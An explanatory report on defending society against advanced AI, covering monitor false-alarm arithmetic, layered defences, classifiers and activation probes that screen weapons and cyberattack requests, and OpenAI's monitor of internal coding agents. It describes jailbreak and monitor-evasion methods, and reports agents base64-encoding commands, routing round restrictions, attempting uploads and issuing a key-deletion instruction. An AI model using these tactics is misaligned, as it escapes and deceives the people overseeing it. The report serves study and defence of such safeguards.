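# Defences against harm from advanced AI: monitoring systems, hardened infrastructure and public adaptation

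## What defending society against advanced AI involves

People can use advanced AI for crime, sabotage or deception, and AI systems can also cause harm by behaving in ways that nobody intended. Developers try to prevent both by changing the models themselves, for instance by training them to refuse dangerous requests. Other defences are based on the assumption that some harmful models will exist anyway, and that some apparently safe ones will fail. Companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Governments and the operators of essential services make their computers and equipment harder to attack and quicker to repair. Members of the public learn to recognise new kinds of deception.

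A monitor is an AI system that reads what another AI system does and flags or blocks what looks harmful. In the simplest case, a chatbot's answer passes through a classifier before it reaches the user. The classifier is a narrow model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and the company withholds any answer classed as harmful. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give this example in the *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety. Monitoring is harder when the system being monitored is an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent can delete files or move money, so its monitor has to follow a whole course of action and may need to interrupt it.

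Hardening protects the targets of an attack. Nearly all software has vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. Much of hardening consists of installing the patch before somebody builds the exploit. Other measures help after an attack has succeeded. For example, a hospital that keeps copies of its records on storage with no network connection can rebuild its systems after criminals have scrambled them, without paying the ransom. The copies are equally useful whether a person or an AI model wrote the malicious program. But the systems that need this protection are changing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks it brings.

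Public learning could include, for example, a campaign before an election that tells voters software can now produce a convincing video of a candidate saying anything. A voter who remembers this would look for a second source before believing a clip. The aim is discernment, the ability to tell true or honest material from false or manipulative material. Distrusting everything is no substitute, because politicians can more easily dismiss a genuine video when the public believes none.

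### From a new capability to a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five steps, which can be used to classify all these measures. Somebody develops a capability (development), and it becomes available to users (diffusion). Somebody then uses it in a way that could do harm, on purpose or by accident (use). A first harmful event results (initial harm), and further damage follows (impact).

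Societal adaptation means changing society to reduce the harm done by an AI capability, assuming the capability already exists and has spread. Other measures act earlier, on development or diffusion, such as training a model to refuse requests or releasing it to a few customers at first. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and building flood defences for the warming that happens regardless. Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation into avoidance, which makes harmful use rarer; defence, which makes harmful use less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage when harmful use succeeds.

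The paper's running example is spear phishing. Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords, money or access, and spear-phishing messages are tailored to one recipient. Suppose a criminal has a general-purpose model write thousands of them to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Sending them is the use. The initial harm comes when an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later and somewhere else, when a foreign state buys the designs, copies the weapon or works out how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

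Avoidance here could mean that the company makes its staff's names and contact details hard to find, so the criminal has less information to use. It could also mean that the police catch and punish enough phishers to deter others.

Defending the company means assuming that the phishing messages will arrive anyway. The company can install tools that warn of suspicious mail and train its staff, though it should measure whether training changes what people click. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to a few employees, who may open them only with a colleague's approval. Restricting access looks like the most reliable measure, because it still gives some protection after somebody clicks.

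Remedy starts after a criminal has broken in. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, a buyer of the stolen designs cannot be sure which to trust. Governments can make it less attractive for engineers to work for the foreign state, since blueprints are often of limited use without people who know how to build from them. Remedies for ordinary fraud are more familiar, and Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* mentions insurance and compensation for victims.

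Nobody in this example needs to know which model wrote the messages or have any control over it. That is the main attraction of adaptation as open-weight models spread, since anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can cheaply retrain it to remove its refusals. The *Singapore Consensus* of July 2026 puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. The cost of matching a given model's performance also falls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls on a few large developers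 will therefore cover a shrinking share of those who can do harm.

Monitors can fall on either side of the line in this framework. A classifier that a chatbot company runs on its own service modifies what that service can do, but has no effect on a model that a criminal has downloaded and runs at home. A filter on the arms manufacturer's mail server may use much the same technology, but it counts as defence and works against messages from any model.

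### What share of alarms are real

Three numbers determine whether anybody can act on a monitor's alarms. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor catches. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all cases that are bad. Then:

share of alarms that are real = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

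The numerator counts the bad cases that set off an alarm, and the denominator adds the harmless cases that set one off too.

A hypothetical company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it catches 90 harmful tasks but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve alarms is real. If checking each alarm takes a person ten minutes, the company needs about 23 people checking alarms all day, and they still won't see the ten harmful tasks the monitor missed.

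| Change to the invented case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Only 10 of the 100,000 tasks are harmful | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Cutting false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real, while even perfect detection barely changes it. As a rule of thumb, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the proportion of bad cases before even half of the alarms are real. Attempts at catastrophic misuse are presumably very rare, so a monitor for them would perform like the one in the bottom row, or worse.

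*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases and still overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

Passing every alarm to a second, slower monitor partly solves this problem. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 81 real alarms and 10 false ones remain. Nearly nine in ten alarms are then real, and a couple of people can check them in a day, but nine more harmful tasks get through.

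### Why layers have to fail independently

Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. Security engineers usually prefer the opposite arrangement, called defence in depth, in which any one layer can stop an attack. This increases false alarms, so three independent layers that each block 1% of harmless cases together block nearly 3%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The slices are safe training, filters on the finished product, tracking after release and the resilience of society.

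Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Independence means that an attack that beats the first layer is no more likely than any other to beat the second. This is a strong assumption, because the attacks that beat the first layer will tend to be the well-made ones. The second factor should be the second layer's miss rate among those attacks, which is probably higher than 10%.

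At the other extreme, all three layers have the same blind spots, so the same 10% of attacks gets through each one and the extra layers add nothing. Even a small overlap lets many more attacks through. Suppose no layer can detect 1% of attacks, perhaps because the attacker writes in a cipher that none of the three can read. If the layers miss the remaining attacks independently, and each still misses 10% of attacks overall, about 1.07% get through. That is nearly eleven times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers were fully independent.

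Attackers can also try more than once. Bengio and colleagues report tests in which prompt injection (feeding a model inputs meant to bypass its safeguards) succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten attempts. Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A monitor that shares training data or an underlying model with the agent it watches could easily have the same blind spots. Physical systems also fail together. New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights ran late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). These are reasons to combine defences that have little in common. For example, a rule that a colleague must approve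 access to a file does not depend on anybody recognising a phishing message, so a message good enough to get past the mail filter is not much more likely to get past the rule.

### The state of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, groups such measures under resilience, which is a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login helps a company resist cyberattacks. Splitting its network into isolated parts lets it absorb an intrusion and keep working. Offline backups help it recover, and reporting the incident helps others adapt before they are attacked.

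Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-made content is still at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work where AI is involved. The examples in the safety report's catalogue come from older threats, so the case for these measures rests largely on analogy. The analogy is probably good for backups, which work the same way whatever caused the damage, but it is weaker for teaching people to spot fakes, because the fakes keep improving.

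Funding is also scarce. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has offered grants of up to £4 million in total for safeguarding societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint fund of $2 million. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has made a much larger pledge of $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it covers. Funding is scarce partly because everyone gains a little from a resilient society, so no single company gains enough to pay for it. Some of the spending could also backfire, because attackers can use the same tools as defenders to find vulnerabilities.

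The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* came out of a May meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It adds societal resilience as a fourth pillar of safety research, alongside the 2025 edition's three pillars of assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. Resilience was added because the growing number of incidents of misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This sets a research priority but leaves open whether resilience will work. Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to prepare for unknown kinds of incident, and that resilience improves with practice but there are few chances to practise. They also note that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents. More research would not have helped much in those cases, because what was lacking was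 incentives.

### The dispute over relying on adaptation

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected part of the defences against AI risk and say that it must become central. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and beyond keeping models from people who would misuse them. But they think that how fast society is transformed will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI advances. On their account, people who see slowing AI down as the main route to safety have accepted the industry's own picture of an all-powerful technology that sweeps institutions aside.

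The habits and procedures that slow the spread of AI through a hospital also delay the hospital's software patches, while criminals can use AI without institutional approval. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, find a response, put it in place and check whether it worked. They acknowledge that AI may produce new risks faster than institutions can complete this cycle. Society took decades, for example, to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood.

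Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has concluded that AI itself must slow down. In June, Amodei (2026) observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years that the US Congress can take to act. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted developers to restrain the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers even that too little, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. These views do not strictly conflict with building resilience, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves grant that slowing down can provide valuable time. The disagreement is about how much time adaptation needs and whether it will get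 that time.

A deeper disagreement concerns AI that is far more capable than the people defending themselves against it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Bensinger and colleagues argue that progress does not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If something similar happens in hacking or biology, the cycle of adaptation fails at its first step, because nobody can study a mild version of the attack before the severe one. They therefore put their hopes in aggressive policy to avert the catastrophe. Go is an imperfect guide, since a program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules,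 but nobody can rehearse the manipulation of a whole country that way. Hacking is closer to Go, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the software.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that defence would advance along with attack. He is responding to a scenario in which AI systems with goals of their own wipe out humanity in 2030. In the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by January 2029. Buterin argues it is implausible that people in such a world would still lack a wearable device that makes and injects protection against infections in real time.

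One reply, in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, is that the defensive technology would come from AI, and that the best AI systems in the scenario are all on the same side. They could fail to produce a device that stood in their way, or produce a poor version. Hundreds of AI companies instead of a handful might not help, because all of them would train with similar methods on similar data. This is the worst case of shared blind spots, because every layer of defence would come from the same source as the attack.

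The prospects look better against people who misuse AI. Frontier models are more capable than the ones anyone can download, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest using that lead to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test of this idea so far. Even Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in the anniversary review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe it as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. But a lead of 3 to 12 months is not long to repair the world's software, and it helps only while the strongest models do what defenders ask.

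## Classifiers that screen questions about weapons

Developers train chatbots to refuse when somebody asks how to make a nerve agent, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Anthropic therefore runs separate classifiers alongside its Claude models. One checks the question, and another checks the answer while Claude is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which was built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

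The main worry was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training can't tell a correct instruction from a wrong one, so an occasional lucky answer is of little use to them.

### From written rules to a working filter

The work starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, gives the example of rules that permit recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. The chemical-weapons rules also permit school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and they forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers refuse too many harmless questions.

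Next, Anthropic turns the rules into training examples using a language model that it has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model writes questions under every heading of the constitution and answers them. Software translates and paraphrases the results and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the content whatever the wording. The team adds a large pool of harmless text from contractors. When a new threat appears, staff can write a new rule and generate examples without waiting to collect dangerous conversations from real users.

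Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trains further on these examples. The first reads the question and can block it before Claude replies. The second follows the answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). After each token it estimates

*p*(*y* = 1 | the first *t* tokens)

where *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Once the estimate passes a fixed threshold, the answer stops. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, with no wait for a check at the end. The drawback is that one high score ends the answer, even if the next sentence would have shown it to be innocent. To prepare the classifier for this, the later part of training increasingly uses the highest score so far in place of the current one, which penalises brief false alarms.

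### What the first version achieved

The published results describe two different systems, a prototype tested by people and an improved version tested by automated attacks. 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody got answers to all ten with a single strategy, even though the graders accepted answers with half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

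The improved version was tested on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Claude failed to block 86% of them with refusal training alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The rise in refusals, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant and applied only to the chemical-weapons rules. Sharma and colleagues found a false alarm rate of about 1.74% when they used the same methods with the wider rules covering all four kinds of weapon.

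In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. After five days, one entrant found a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. The conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader showed them whether each answer was good enough, whereas somebody trying to make a real weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week.

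An attacker who gets only some of the answers may not be able to complete a long process. The best participant in the prototype test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting full answers to all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that the classifiers could cut the help available for long processes by several orders of magnitude. The steps are probably not independent, though, because a method that works on one will often work on the next.

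### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged rebuild of the system. The first stage replaced the two separate checks with one classifier that reads the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. This halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but required 50% more computation.

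The team then put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one to check all traffic and pass on about 10% of it. A false alarm by the small classifier led only to a check by the larger one, so the team could make the small one very sensitive without annoying users. In the final version, a probe that reads Claude's internal activations replaced the small classifier and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

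| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the most solid result. The final system needs about a twenty-ninth of the computing of the older design, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The post also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third.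 The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means that one exchange in 2,000 is refused. If fewer than one exchange in 4,000 is a real attempt to get help with weapons, most of those refusals fall on harmless questions, for the base-rate reasons given in the previous section.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over some 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Even if the system were no better than the older design, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in that many attempts. Outside the bounty programme, experts found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

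### Reading a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The model uses them to choose its next token and then discards them. A probe is a small detector that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until harmful text scores high and harmless text scores low.

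Probes take little extra computation because they read internal values that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe that reads all of the model's layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Probes also make somewhat different mistakes from separate classifiers, and layers of defence need this partial independence. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and the probe adds almost no computation.

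*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind for a harder problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests can look very like the questions that security engineers ask every day. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and cover only the user's prompt, not the model's answer.

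Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so a harmful request of 50 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code makes up less than 0.006% of the tokens averaged. The averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. A probe can use the highest single score instead, but then any one of a million harmless tokens may score high by chance and trigger a false alarm. One probe of this kind flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

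The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. A small neural network gives each token a value *v*, for how harmful it looks, and a weight *a*, for how much it should count. For every run of ten consecutive tokens the probe computes

weighted average = Σ(*a* × *v*) / Σ*a*

and the highest of these averages becomes the score for the whole prompt. A harmful sentence can fill a run of ten tokens, while a single odd token has less influence. The table compares this design with the two simpler ones, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when the researchers asked it to judge each prompt.

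| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe using the highest score | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Probe using runs of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

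On single prompts, the selected probe performs about as well as the full language model and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It does worse on conversations that become malicious over several turns, and it missed 42% of prompts that the researchers had disguised to evade detection, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also flagged about 7% of legitimate short questions about security. Kramár and colleagues describe the overall performance as comparable, using a score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but it means two detectors with similar scores can catch very different numbers of attacks.

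Most of these errors come from text unlike the training examples. Training a probe directly on long prompts cut its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive, and no detector was best on every kind of prompt. A probe's error rates are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform when people start using the model in a new way. Anthropic argues that attackers find a model's activations harder to manipulate than its answers, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The two systems are hard to compare directly, since Anthropic's probe reads every layer and covers answers as well as prompts.

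As at Anthropic, combining classifiers gave the best results. When the probe passed its least certain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a combination can beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide. Google has since added probes that detect cyberattack requests to the public versions of Gemini.

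### Where the screen does not reach

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. This is true of a model that runs on the developer's servers, but the developer's classifiers don't screen questions put to a downloaded copy. Probes, which read a model's activations, don't help either, because the person running the copy decides whether to use them. For any given ability, server-side screening therefore mostly delays misuse until a downloadable model has the same ability.

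Hosted services also differ, and a person refused by one company can try another. Anthropic screens questions and answers together, while the published tests of Google's probes cover only prompts. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's first stage as a topic filter that picks out biology in general, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreaks. A single company can also offer several levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted.

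Companies also adjust how strict their classifiers are. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A cut that large suggests that biologists had been blocked much more often than the average refusal rate implied. A classifier that refuses one exchange in 2,000 overall may refuse a large share of a microbiologist's questions.

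Sometimes the classifier is not switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without its bioweapon classifiers. Contractors are presumably less likely than the public to include somebody planning an attack. Still, testing the classifier would not have revealed this gap, because the fault was in where the company had applied it. A similar fault occurred in the 2025 prototype test, when a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

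### How much harm there was to prevent

Blocking an answer prevents harm only if the answer would have helped. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the difference between the groups estimates the help that a perfect screen would have removed.

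Participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and equipment but no written procedures, and they had to work out which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

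The models did help with parts of the work. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

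With only nine successes on the main measure, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous process. We can learn little from the study about people with scientific training, which matters because, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

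The trial's biggest limitation is that it tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A perfect screen would probably have prevented little harm from novices using those models. But a screen that needs only about 1% more computing does not have to prevent much harm to be worth running, provided that it does not interfere with most biologists' work.

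### Stronger models and the release pause

Anthropic now sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. It reports that the model shares several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

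The people in the CB-1 definition resemble the participants in the trial, for whom the 2025 models made little difference. Anthropic's judgement is compatible with that result, because the models have improved a great deal in a year. But the judgement draws on Anthropic's own evaluations, and the trial showed that models can do very well on biology tests while giving novices little help in the lab. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be the most direct way to check whether models that meet the threshold give people the help its definition describes.

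On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the next model is delayed by six weeks, and that Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

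One likely reason for the pause, based on the September system cards, is that more sensitive classifiers block more legitimate work. Anthropic has to make its classifiers more sensitive as its models become more capable, because each missed request could do more damage. It had already accepted more false alarms for cyberattacks, setting a wider safety margin on both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 while it tried to bring them down. Only a better classifier can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. Anthropic has more evidence than anyone about how its safeguards perform, and it loses sales by waiting, so the pause is a fairly strong sign that it does not expect its current safeguards to be good enough for its next models.

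The pause has no effect on models that other developers release for download. If the lag of 3 to 12 months given in the *Singapore Consensus* holds for biology, a downloadable model with the abilities of Opus 5.5 will appear by about September 2027.

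## An AI monitor for coding agents at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reads whole sessions of the coding agents its own staff use. A filter that checks one question and one answer is of little use against an agent that works for hours, because each command can look ordinary by itself and the harm may only show in the sequence of commands or in the agent's reasons for them. Agents used inside AI companies also have unusual access. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that these companies now use them for safety research and for training models. A misaligned agent could therefore sabotage the research meant to find out how dangerous it is.

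### From a finished session to a reviewer

The monitor reads the full record of a session, which engineers call a trajectory. This includes everything the agent saw, every command it ran and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. In March the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, and it covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. It flags actions that depart from what the user wanted or break company policy, according to the news article *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. The monitor reads a conversation only after it has ended, reportedly within 30 minutes (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*), although the news article calls this real-time monitoring.

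The monitor also grades how serious each case is. OpenAI reserves the top level for rare forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model hides its aims and works towards them consistently. Moderate cases go to people on the company's safety oversight and security incident teams.

### The first five months

By the time of the disclosure, OpenAI had run the system for five months over tens of millions of sessions. SecurityBrief reports that no real session reached the top level and about 1,000 reached the moderate level. Many of those were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels, and found others that they had not reported.

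Some agents encoded their commands in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, to get them past a monitor. Others called different versions of themselves to get round a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In the oddest case, an automated loop asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent started answering with instructions aimed at whatever was reading its replies, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. Some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the loop stop.

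OpenAI found overall that its agents too readily work around restrictions that block their task. It had seen no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. This is less worrying than sabotage would have been, but an encoded command is just as hard to oversee when the agent is only trying to finish its work.

### How rare false alarms have to be

OpenAI gave the number of sessions only as "tens of millions", so nobody outside the company can calculate the exact alert rate. Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions reached a person. As an example, suppose there were 30 million sessions over 150 days, or 200,000 a day. The 1,000 moderate alerts would then come to about seven a day, or one in 30,000 sessions. Suppose also that a person needs ten minutes to check an alert and works eight hours a day.

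| Assumed false alarm rate | False alarms a day | Staff needed to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 42 people |
| 0.1% | 200 | 4 people |
| 0.01% | 20 | 1 person for 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.0033% (1 in 30,000) | 7 | 1 person for about 70 minutes |

At ten minutes per check, a single reviewer could keep up only if the false alarm rate stayed below about 1 in 4,200. A session that lasted hours would probably take longer to check. If each check took an hour, the limit would be 1 in 25,000.

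OpenAI's monitor would meet that stricter limit in this example even if all its moderate alerts had been false. But a monitor may raise few alerts because it is accurate or because it misses real cases, and the number of alerts doesn't show which. Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert when real cases are this rare. If ten of the 30 million sessions were dangerous and the monitor caught nine of them, reviewers would read more than 100 alerts for each real one.

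At Anthropic, software does most of this sorting. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, roughly one or two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people read about 50. Reading all 100,000 at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people working full time. Filtering is unavoidable at this volume, but it adds another stage at which a real case can be missed.

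### Why employee reports are a weak test

The monitor flagged everything employees had reported, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence of its overall detection rate if employees notice only the obvious cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 misbehaving sessions, 20 are blatant and 80 are well hidden, and employees report ten of the blatant ones. A monitor that catches all 20 blatant cases and none of the hidden ones would flag every session employees reported but only 20% of the total.

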